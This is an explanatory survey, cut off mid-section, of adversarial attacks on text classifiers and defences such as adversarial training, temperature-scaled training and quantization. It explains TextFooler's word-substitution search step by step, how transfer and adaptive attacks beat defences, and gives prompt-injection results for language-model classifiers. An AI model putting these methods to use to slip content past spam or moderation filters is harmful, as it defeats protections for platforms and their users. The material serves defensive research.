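# Combining adversarial defences for text classifiers without losing accuracy on clean inputs

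## How text classifiers are attacked and how a defence is scored

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Spam filters, content moderation systems and tools that sort customer reviews into positive and negative all work this way. Developers usually build one by fine-tuning a language model, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of text and training it further on labelled examples of the task.

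Text classifiers do well on ordinary text but are easy to fool. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered, often by swapping a few words for near-synonyms, so that the classifier's answer changes but a human reader would still give it the original label. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested such an attack on BERT, a Google language model that is the standard test case in this research. They fine-tuned it on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and it labelled 91.5% of the 1,821 test sentences correctly. After they ran an attack program called TextFooler on each sentence, accuracy fell to 6.6%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

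Researchers have proposed many defences. Most stop some attacks but not others, and several make the classifier less accurate on unaltered text, which is most of what most systems receive. This is why researchers are interested in combining partial defences, which might together give protection that none gives alone, ideally without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. Whether a combination achieves this depends heavily on which attacks are used and how the results are scored.

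### From words to a probability

BERT first splits an input such as "a refreshingly warm and funny film" into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of rarer words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base model, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Twelve layers then revise each vector based on the others, so "warm" gets a different vector in a film review than in a weather report. A small final layer turns the result into one raw score (a logit) per class.

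Raw scores can be any size. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the raw score of class i. With a raw score of 2 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the probability of "positive" is about 0.95. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability.

Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts, so an attacker on text has to search among whole-word substitutions. Access to the classifier's output probabilities makes that search much easier, because they show whether a substitution helped even when the predicted label has not yet changed.

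### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a word-substitution attack that is still the usual benchmark. It replaces words with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. It uses only the probabilities returned for each submitted text and doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. That fall is the word's importance score. If the deletion alone flips the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability. It then sorts the words by score and drops stop words such as "the" and "when".
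2. For the most important word, collect up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. Keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the sentence and compare the new sentence with the old one, using a separate model called the Universal Sentence Encoder. Discard candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.
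4. If any surviving candidate flips the label, take the one closest in meaning to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability most, and go on to the next word. If the words run out, the attack has failed.

Here is a short run on the sentence above. The probabilities are illustrative, chosen to show the mechanism and not measured on any model.

| Text submitted | Probability of "positive" (illustrative) |
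|---|---|
| a refreshingly warm and funny film | 0.96 |
| … with "funny" deleted | 0.71 |
| … with "warm" deleted | 0.84 |
| … with "refreshingly" deleted | 0.90 |
| … with "film" deleted | 0.95 |
| a refreshingly warm and **amusing** film | 0.93 |
| a refreshingly warm and **comical** film | 0.68 |
| a refreshingly **hot** and comical film | 0.57 |
| a refreshingly **toasty** and comical film | 0.41 |

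"Funny" has the largest drop, so the program replaces it first. "Laughable" would probably flip the label at once, but it turns praise into mockery, so the similarity check should reject it. Of the remaining candidates, "comical" lowers the probability of "positive" the most, so the program keeps it. The program then replaces "warm" with "toasty", which takes the probability below one half. The label changes to "negative" and the search ends. The resulting English is odd, but no reader would take it for a bad review.

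On MR, another collection of film-review sentences, averaging 20 words each, Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words and submitted 166 texts per sentence on average. The ranking in step 1 accounts for most of this drop: when the team changed the same share of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. In *Evasion Attacks*, a small student study, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) tried edits without any search on a spam filter that was 98.75% accurate. They replaced letters with digits, added stray spaces and appended a polite closing phrase to a few spam messages, but the filter classified none of them as legitimate.

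To test whether altered texts keep their labels, Jin and colleagues had human judges classify the original and altered versions of 100 film-review examples made to fool an older kind of neural network. The labels matched 92% of the time. Some of the mismatches are ordinary disagreement over hard sentences, but in others the meaning probably did change, and attack scores count those cases as the classifier's mistakes.

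### Other attacks, and what the attacker can see

Attacks differ first in what they edit. Character edits misspell words, word edits replace them, and sentence edits paraphrase the whole text. Most work on defending classifiers concerns word edits. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, compared eleven defences under a shared set of attacks, and their choices and those of later studies come mostly from this list:

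- PWWS ranks words by their effect on the output, takes synonyms from a lexical database and chooses greedily, one word at a time.
- PSO (particle swarm optimisation) evolves a whole population of altered sentences. Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, needed about four hours to generate their examples with it, against one hour with TextFooler.
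- TextBugger mixes misspellings with word replacements.
- DeepWordBug puts typos into the important words.
- BERT-Attack has BERT itself propose replacements that fit the surrounding words.
- BAE masks a word and has BERT fill the gap, and it can also insert new words.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute gradients, which measure how fast the model's error would rise as each word vector shifts, and use them to rank the words without deleting them one by one. TextFooler and the attacks in the list need only the model's probabilities. Attacks are hardest when a service returns only a label, which is common in practice.

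*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) works in that last setting. It masks random parts of a text to find a small group of words whose presence keeps the label unchanged, then replaces those words. With 100 submissions per text, it overturned 30.6% of BERT's correct answers on SST-2 and 29.6% of those from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a newer and larger language model. Without fine-tuning, the figure for Qwen2.5 was 52.6%.

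Access to a model's gradients does not guarantee a stronger attack. In *WADBERT* (2026), which presents a detector for malicious web requests, the one attack that used gradients had the highest success rate of the five tested. But in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026), a related gradient-guided attack, A2T, reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews to 59.8%, while BAE, which does not use gradients, reduced it to 36.5%. BAE submitted more than three times as many texts per review, so the extra attempts probably explain part of the difference.

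### What the scores measure

Four numbers recur in the literature.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly.
- **Accuracy under attack** is the share of all test texts still labelled correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one. Texts that the classifier got wrong from the start count as wrong.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of initially correct answers that the attacker manages to change.
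- **Query count** is the average number of texts the attacker submits to the classifier per attacked text. A defence that raises it makes the attack slower and easier to notice, even where the attack still succeeds.

The first three are tied together:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Wang and Lin's undefended BERT had an accuracy of 91.54% on clean inputs and 6.59% under attack, which implies an attack success rate of 1 − 6.59/91.54, or 92.8%. Under TextBugger, the same model's accuracy was 28.08%, which implies a success rate of 69.3%.

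The conversion is exact only when all the numbers come from the same texts. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set of AG News, a collection of short news items in four topics, but ran their attacks on a random sample of 1,000 items from that set. BERT was 94.5% accurate on clean texts and 19.1% accurate under TextFooler. The formula gives a success rate of 79.8%. They report 79.6% because BERT was slightly less accurate on the sample than on the full set, but a gap this small is harmless.

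A more serious problem is that papers define "adversarial accuracy" differently. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines it as 100 minus the attack success rate, while Neshaei and colleagues use it for the accuracy that remains after an attack. If one classifier has 95% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate, and a second has 80% and 45%, the first classifies 47.5% of all texts correctly under attack and the second 44%. By the "100 minus" definition, the second scores higher, 55 to 50, although it classifies fewer texts correctly both before and after the attack. This definition therefore overstates the performance of a defence that sacrifices clean accuracy, which makes it a poor measure for anyone trying to avoid that sacrifice.

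How much clean accuracy is worth giving up depends on how often attacks happen. If a defence loses c points of clean accuracy and gains g points of accuracy under attack, it prevents more errors than it causes when the share of attacked inputs exceeds c / (c + g), the break-even attack rate. A defence that loses 1 point and gains 20 reduces total errors when attackers alter more than about 5% of the inputs. One that loses 3 points for the same gain needs an attack rate above about 13%, which few ordinary review sites are likely to face.

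### Limits on the attacker

Accuracy under attack means little unless the limits on the attacker are known. An attacker who can change every word and make unlimited submissions will beat almost any classifier, and with enough changes the result is a different text. Li and colleagues therefore set four limits, which they applied to AG News and to IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews.

| Limit | Setting | Why loosening it lowers accuracy under attack |
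|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the altered text to the original | at least 0.84 | Substitutes that fit the meaning less well become available |
| Synonyms tried per word | at most 50 | Each word offers more chances of a damaging substitute |
| Share of words changed | at most 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB | Small losses of probability add up over more words |
| Queries | at most 50 times the number of words in the text | The search can try more words and more combinations |

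When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's similarity check, BERT's accuracy on MR fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Li and colleagues increased the number of synonyms from 10 and saw accuracy fall, then level off at around 50 synonyms, so they stopped there. Their limits on changed words differ less in word count than in percentage, since 30% of an average AG News item is 13 words and 10% of an average IMDB review is about 20. The query limit allows some 2,200 submissions for the news item and over 10,000 for the review. That is ample for a greedy attack, which replaces each word at most once, but not for PSO, which Li and colleagues left out of their comparison because it was slow and did poorly under the cap.

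Singh and colleagues' own attack, GAversary, evolves lists of word replacements under looser rules, with no minimum similarity and no check on part of speech. It cut BERT's accuracy on MR from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE cut it to 36.5%. However, it changed 20.7% of the words against BAE's 13.7%, and used about twice as many queries. In one news item it replaced "Congress" with "Senate", which keeps the topic but changes the facts. GAversary's advantage comes partly from better search and partly from the looser rules, and the published figures do not separate the two.

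The query limit can distort results even more, in the defender's favour. There is no agreed limit. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* sets none, while Liang and colleagues allow 100 queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, also capped TextFooler at 100 queries, and TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB was 7.1%. Without a cap, Jin and colleagues' figures for the same kind of model and data imply 85%. The two BERT models are not identical, but the main reason for the gap is that TextFooler uses about one query per word just to rank the words. IMDB reviews average over 200 words, so in a typical review it reaches the cap before it has replaced anything.

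### Attacks that get round the limits, and attacks that know the defence

Liu and colleagues' own method needs far fewer queries. It uses transferred examples, which are texts altered to fool one model and then tried on another. The attacker assembles a group of four other classifiers, weights them in several different ways, searches for altered texts that lower the group's confidence, and sends only the ten most promising to the target. Against BERT, this succeeded on 70.2% of MR sentences and 99.1% of IMDB reviews. It also changed 75.3% of the correct answers from Google Cloud's sentiment service on a sample of 100 Yelp reviews, and 64.4% of GPT-3.5's answers on a larger Yelp sample. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and these results don't show how the strongest current systems would fare. But a limit on queries will not protect the many deployed classifiers that are no stronger than the ones tested.

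The same study shows that testing against a fixed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues tested a BERT model protected by a published defence called SHIELD. On IMDB, TextFooler with 100 queries succeeded 4.1% of the time, but its success rate was only 7.1% with no defence in place. The transfer attack succeeded 97.9% of the time.

That attack was not even aimed at SHIELD. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, is a harder test. Hummel and colleagues cite earlier work by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showing that many apparently successful defences fail against adaptive attacks. Neshaei and colleagues instead generated altered texts once and gave the same texts to the original and the defended model, so no attacker searched for the defended model's own weak points.

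Text defences that take a vote over many slightly altered copies of an input show how an attack can be adapted to a defence. Li and colleagues explain that the vote tends to be nearly unanimous, so the reported probability is close to 0 or 1 and barely changes when a single word is replaced. TextFooler relies on those small changes and skips a word when it finds none. An attacker who knew about the vote would switch to a method that needs only labels, or try to recover the raw scores behind the vote. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers testing such a defence average the raw scores instead of counting votes, so that standard attacks can detect the effect of changing a word.

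## The case for training one robust model

If a classifier changes its prediction when "toasty" replaces "warm", its training has left a flaw, and many researchers think the right response is to fix the model itself. A robust model would not need an input filter or a vote over several copies. The extra computation would happen only during training, so each prediction would take as long as before. There would also be no separate component for an attacker to bypass.

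The best evidence for this view comes from Li and colleagues' comparison of eleven defences. The most effective defence against TextFooler on AG News was a single BERT model fine-tuned with FreeLB++. This raised accuracy under attack from 19.1% to 51.5% and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 95.1%. A defence that improves both scores has a break-even attack rate of zero, so it is worth using even if nobody attacks. If such gains held generally, there would be little reason to accept the running cost of extra layers.

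### An attacker inside the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each text instead:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, E for the average over the training examples, L for the loss, and A(x) for the alterations of text x that leave its true label y unchanged. The inner maximum is the attacker's search, and the outer minimum is the defender's training. The search has to run throughout training, because an altered text that fools the model early on may not fool it a thousand updates later.

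With images, the inner search takes fairly little compute because a program can change every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the loss. Words can't be changed in this way. Yoo and Qi (2021) state in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* that a text of N words with M possible substitutes for each has (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions. A 20-word sentence with ten substitutes per word has about 7 × 10²⁰.

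Greedy attacks such as TextFooler test only a tiny fraction of these, but they are still slow. Yoo and Qi needed 17,268 seconds to run TextFooler on 1,000 IMDB reviews. At that rate, one pass over their 20,000 training reviews would take four days, and training needs several passes.

### Adding attacked texts to the training set

The most direct way to speed up adversarial training is to use a faster attack and attack fewer texts. Yoo and Qi's method, A2T, ranks words by gradient and checks similarity with a smaller model than TextFooler uses, which cut the time to attack 1,000 reviews to 5,988 seconds. They train for one round on clean data and then three on a mixture of clean and altered texts. Before each mixed round, they attack the current model until they have enough altered texts to equal 20% of the training set. The clean and altered texts count equally in the loss.

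Training this way reduced the success rate of the attack used in training by up to 70% and gave some protection against other word-substitution attacks. Synonyms from word vectors could raise clean accuracy, while replacements from BERT tended to lower it, probably because BERT's replacements fit the grammar but sometimes change the meaning, leaving some altered training texts with the wrong label.

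Yoo and Qi's A2T-trained model was over 70% accurate on IMDB and Yelp texts that had all fooled the undefended BERT. Those texts were transferred from attacks on the undefended model, so the result doesn't measure the A2T-trained model's accuracy under fresh attacks.

Li and colleagues ran new attacks against each defended model. Adding attacked texts to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News to 38.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. MixADA, which also trains on blends of examples, did no better. The gain was smaller on the longer IMDB reviews, and under BERT-Attack it nearly vanished (7.4%, against 5.8% with no defence). The defender also has to choose an attack to train on before knowing which one an attacker will use.

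Training on several attacks at once helps a little. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, trained five models for Bangla sentiment classification on altered texts from every attack family in their study. After this training, TextFooler still overturned 30.9% of correct answers and BAE overturned 51.7%, compared with 56.2% for BAE when they trained on paraphrases alone. They did not attack undefended versions of these models, so the total gain from training is unknown.

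### Shifting word vectors instead of words

A second answer moves the search from words to word vectors, where small nudges are possible again. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

1. Add a small random shift δ to the word vectors of a training text.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Move δ a fixed distance α in that direction.
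4. If δ is now longer than a limit ε, shrink it back to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 K times, then update the model's weights using the shifted vectors.

In symbols, with g_t for the gradient at step t and Π for the shrinking in step 4:

δ_{t+1} = Π_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ( δ_t + α · g_t / ‖g_t‖ )

The shifted vectors usually correspond to no real word. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a strength, because an attacker who can move vectors freely has options that an attacker limited to real words lacks. The argument holds only if ε is large enough for the search to reach the vectors of the words a real attacker would substitute.

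PGD needs K forward and backward passes through the model for each update, while ordinary training needs one. Each backward pass also yields the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation, so Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB averages these gradients over all K steps and then updates the weights once. In effect, FreeLB trains the model on K shifted copies of each text, while PGD uses only the last.

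Zhu and colleagues used adversarial training to improve clean performance rather than to stop attackers. BERT's average score on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4. In image recognition, by contrast, they cite losses of 10 to 15 points of clean accuracy from adversarial training. This difference is a large part of the appeal of adversarial training for text, although the reason for it is disputed.

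As a defence, the original form is modest. Li and colleagues measured 24.8% under TextFooler on AG News with PGD and 31.6% with FreeLB.

### Training over the region spanned by a word's synonyms

PGD and FreeLB let the search move equally far in every direction, including directions in which no synonym lies. A third group of methods uses the synonyms themselves to mark out the search area. *Less is More* gives the usual formula. *Less is More* (2023) replaces the vector of word i with a weighted average of the vectors of its synonyms:

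x̃ᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ, with every wⱼ > 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

For "warm", one mixture might be 60% "warm", 30% "hot" and 10% "toasty". All possible mixtures form the convex hull of the synonyms, the smallest region without dents that contains every synonym. Training then uses gradients to adjust the mixture weights wⱼ and find the mixture with the highest loss.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021), which introduced ASCC, explains that this region is a good choice because it includes every permitted substitute, contains little else that would make the task needlessly hard, and is continuous, so gradient methods can search it. DNE, from *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020), draws random mixtures from the region, then starts from them to search for the worst points nearby.

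DNE and ASCC protect less well when the defender's synonym list differs from the attacker's. When Li and colleagues gave the defender the attacker's own list, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 44.9% for DNE and 39.0% for ASCC. With a different list, it fell to 28.7% and 28.2%. The two lists overlapped heavily, so even a defender who guesses the attacker's list fairly well loses much of the benefit. Both methods also lowered accuracy on clean inputs, with ASCC losing more than four points on IMDB.

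### What FreeLB++ changed

FreeLB++ uses no synonym list. Li and colleagues removed the limit ε from FreeLB and let the search run for more steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB). The table gives their results for BERT in per cent. TA-VAT and InfoBERT also train on shifted word vectors.

| Training method | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
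|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 11.3 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 27.0 |
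| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

Earlier work typically set the limit ε to about 0.01, which probably kept the search too close to the original words to reach the substitutes that attackers use. When Li and colleagues raised it to 1 for PGD, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 45.2%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Removing the limit made no further difference. The search is still bounded without it, because each step moves δ by at most α, so after t steps its length is at most about tα. The number of steps then determines the size of the search area.

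More steps help only up to a point. Clean accuracy peaked at 5 steps, and accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD before it also fell. Li and colleagues suggest that after many steps the shifted vectors no longer resemble the original text, so the model has to give the old label to inputs it no longer fits and becomes worse at handling ordinary text.

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack peak at different numbers of steps, so training one robust model still means choosing between them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) varied the number of steps on SST-2 in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Going from 5 to 15 steps raised FreeLB++'s accuracy under TextFooler from 27.5% to 36.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.1%. The extra ten steps reduce total errors only if attackers alter more than about 18% of the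 inputs.

Thirty steps also require thirty passes through the model for every weight update. This computation grows with the size of the model, and it affects which methods people use in practice. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on logical reasoning, tried plain FreeLB on a small model but dropped it for a larger one, after a method that needs less computation and also rewards consistent predictions had given exactly the same score.

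Xu and colleagues shifted the model's weights as well as its word vectors during training. Their method, MAWP, reached 58.4% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB with a clean accuracy of 93.2%, the best result for a single BERT model on that dataset in either study. FreeLB++ reached 48.2% in the same test.

### Training for less extreme probabilities

Another group of methods changes what the model learns to output and leaves the inputs alone. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest, which rewards ever more extreme scores. Label smoothing makes these targets less extreme. With two classes and a smoothing coefficient of 0.2, the targets become 0.9 and 0.1, and widening the gap between the raw scores beyond about 2.2 no longer reduces the training loss.

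A raised training temperature works differently. The program divides the raw scores by a number T before the softmax. A gap of 3 between the raw scores normally gives a probability of 0.95. With T = 10 the same gap gives only 0.57, so the model keeps learning from an example that ordinary training would treat as nearly finished. Wang and Lin tested this method under the name TTSO, with T = 10 throughout. They also proposed a variant, TTSO++, which changes the temperature from one example to the next:

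T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. It is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one class and largest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, H(p) cannot exceed 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), so T stays between 10 and 10.35. This adjustment is very small, so most of the benefit must come from the fixed temperature. Consistent with this, BERT's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler was 41.6% with TTSO and 43.3% with TTSO++.

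Besides SST-2 and MR, Wang and Lin's benchmark covers two classification tasks on pairs of sentences. In MRPC the classifier decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in SciTail whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy, then its accuracy under TextFooler.

| Training method | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 / 6.6 | 85.6 / 3.9 | 84.4 / 2.3 | 92.8 / 44.5 |
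| PGD | 92.6 / 8.7 | 85.9 / 12.9 | 84.1 / 9.9 | 93.1 / 50.2 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 / 8.6 | 86.3 / 6.7 | 85.5 / 11.5 | 93.6 / 47.0 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8 / 12.3 | 86.6 / 13.6 | 84.5 / 6.3 | 92.3 / 48.0 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8 / 43.3 | 86.0 / 38.1 | 83.5 / 42.5 | 93.7 / 54.5 |

The pattern holds for other models. With TTSO++, accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 was 48.9% for RoBERTa, a better-trained relative of BERT, and 56.1% for DeBERTa, a later design. With PGD, both were below 9%. On MR, PGD lowered DeBERTa's clean accuracy from 90.7% to 89.2% and its accuracy under attack from 9.9% to 5.4%.

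TTSO++ lowers clean accuracy only slightly. RoBERTa on MR had one of the larger losses, at one point, but gained more than 36 points under TextFooler, so it is more accurate overall if at least 3% of inputs are TextFooler attacks. TTSO++ also adds little training time. When Wang and Lin trained RoBERTa on three datasets, PGD took between 4.1 and 10.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB between 2.2 and 3.1 times, and TTSO++ 1.1 times.

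These results seem to make a stronger case for training one model than FreeLB++ does. However, if the program stops dividing the raw scores by T after training, their wider spread produces probabilities very close to 0 or 1. These hinder TextFooler just as a near-unanimous vote does, so part of the gain may disappear against an attacker who rescales the scores first.

### Why the two benchmarks disagree about adversarial training

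Li and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is the most effective defence, while Wang and Lin found it nearly useless on short sentences. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in their settings.

Wang and Lin did not include FreeLB++. They ran PGD and FreeLB with 5 steps of 0.03 from a starting shift of about 0.05, so the shift δ could grow to roughly 0.2 at most, well below their limit of 1. As in FreeLB++, no limit constrained δ in practice, but these runs took too few steps to make use of that.

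The attack settings also differed. Li and colleagues set the limits described earlier, while Wang and Lin used the attack programs' default settings. Xu and colleagues tested FreeLB++ with 10 steps both with and without those limits, which shows how much the limits affect accuracy. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler in per cent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, with limits | FreeLB++, with limits | Ordinary training, no limits | FreeLB++, no limits |
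|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19.9 | 33.8 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| AG News | 23.9 | 47.6 | 14.2 | 28.2 |
| IMDB | 26.9 | 48.2 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

Without limits on the attacker, the benefit of FreeLB++ almost disappears on SST-2, which fits Wang and Lin's low figures for the related methods. On AG News, it shrinks from 24 points to 14. FreeLB++ is a real improvement over ordinary training, but the often-quoted 51.5% was measured on news items, with a particular number of steps and a limited attacker.

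### What stays unprotected

Even if the best reported results are accurate, they leave many inputs vulnerable. In its best result, FreeLB++ fails on 48.5% of AG News items under TextFooler, and TTSO++ with DeBERTa fails on 44% of SST-2 sentences. An attacker who succeeds about half the time has little reason to stop, particularly a spammer who can send many different messages.

Protection also depends on the attack. Under BERT-Attack, FreeLB++ scored 41.8% on AG News, slightly below plain FreeLB's 43.9%. BERT-Attack does not pick words from a fixed list of near-synonyms, so FreeLB++'s longer search may not cover its substitutions well.

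The gap widens when the attack is of a different kind. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts instead of labelling them, such as the rerankers that sort search results by relevance. The attacks either edited words and letters or inserted whole sentences.

Training a reranker on inserted sentences cut the success rate of that attack from 21.1% to 0.2%. It didn't protect against edits, and both typos and gradient-guided word swaps succeeded slightly more often than before. Training on typos protected against typos but left inserted sentences as effective as before.

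Supporters of the one-model view can reply that training should include every known kind of attack. Tamber and colleagues tried this with a reranker, combining typos, gradient-guided swaps, PGD and inserted sentences in its training. Inserted sentences then succeeded only 0.3% of the time, and typos 80.8%, down from 94.2%. The typo attack was allowed a generous 512 rounds of edits, and the average number it needed more than doubled. The reranker also ranked ordinary search results slightly better than the original. But swaps proposed by a language model remained almost as effective, succeeding 92.4% of the time, compared with 93.8% before.

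### Does a larger model solve the problem?

Almost all of these experiments used BERT or models of similar size, with at most a few hundred million parameters. Today's large language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and their better grasp of language might make attacks that swap words for synonyms harmless.

Wang and Lin left such models out of their attacks because the ones they tried were less accurate on clean text. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, prompted without examples, scored 89.5% on SST-2, below BERT's 91.5%. That comparison is out of date, and it compared prompted models with fine-tuned ones. In the label-only test by Liang and colleagues described earlier, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 was barely more robust than BERT.

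Howe, McKenzie and colleagues published the most systematic study of model size, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, in 2024 and an extended version in 2025. They fine-tuned classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, using Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a family of research models. Their main attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose ten tokens and appends them to the text. The added tokens are usually gibberish, so the threat differs from synonym swaps, but a spam filter could well face it.

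Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. On the simple task of picking the longer of two words, size made no difference.

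Commercial models show no clear pattern either. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tested six language models as sentiment classifiers under prompt injection, where the attacker hides an instruction to the model in the text. The models received no examples of the task. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Under prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.5 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 82.5 |
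| Mistral Large | 90.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 89.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 73.0 | 50.0 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate model on clean text, but it lost by far the most accuracy under attack and ended up about as accurate as a coin toss. Perhaps a model that follows instructions more readily also follows an attacker's instructions more readily. Stronger models have appeared since, but these results give no reason to expect that capability alone will protect them.

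Adversarial training seems to work better on larger models. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports larger gains for the large versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2 than for the small ones, under both TextFooler and A2T, although clean accuracy fell. Howe and colleagues saw no loss of clean accuracy in most cases. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked texts to the training data and trained again. After five rounds, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation in total.

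The protection again weakened against unfamiliar attacks. Howe and colleagues trained their models against attacks that place tokens at the end of a text. When the tokens were placed 90% of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their protection, but the smaller ones lost much of it. When the tokens were placed at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation attackers and defenders need. At every model size they tested, if both sides doubled their computation, the attacker gained. However, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it. This is the most hopeful finding for the one-model view, but it is an extrapolation beyond the models tested, and it assumes that the defender has trained against the right attack.

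## The case for lower numerical precision, alone and in mixed ensembles

The training methods above require extra computation, and the best of them still left about half of the attacked texts misclassified. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, requires almost no extra computation. Many developers already use it to fit a model onto a small device or to speed up predictions. If it also made classifiers harder to fool, they would get that protection without extra work.

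Neshaei and colleagues argue that lowering a model's numerical precision, known as quantization, makes it more robust to adversarial attacks. They quantized two trained language models and measured an average gain of 18.68 points in accuracy under attack. The main dispute is whether that gain would hold if an attacker targeted the quantized model itself. A related proposal combines the votes of quantized models with those of a full-precision model, in the hope of recovering any accuracy lost on clean inputs.

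### Rounding to 256 values

An 8-bit integer can take 256 values. To store decimals this way, a program spreads the 256 values evenly over the range that the decimals cover. The mapping is

r = S(q − Z)

where q is the stored integer and r is the decimal it stands for. S, the scale, is the gap between neighbouring values. Z, the zero point, is the integer that stands for 0. The scale depends on the range of the decimals (d) and the range of the integers (q):

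S = (d_max − d_min) / (q_max − q_min)

Suppose the numbers in one layer run from −1.00 to 1.55 and the integers from 0 to 255. Then S = 2.55 / 255 = 0.01, and Z = 100. To store a number, the program divides it by S, adds Z and rounds to the nearest integer.

| Original number | Before rounding | Stored integer | Number recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.337 | 133.7 | 134 | 0.34 |
| 0.342 | 134.2 | 134 | 0.34 |
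| 0.346 | 134.6 | 135 | 0.35 |

The first two numbers differ by 0.005 and round to the same value. The second and third differ by only 0.004 but are 0.01 apart after rounding. So rounding removes some small differences and enlarges others. A wider range of numbers in the layer makes the rounding coarser. If one number were 24.5, S would rise to 0.1 and all three numbers would round to 0.3.

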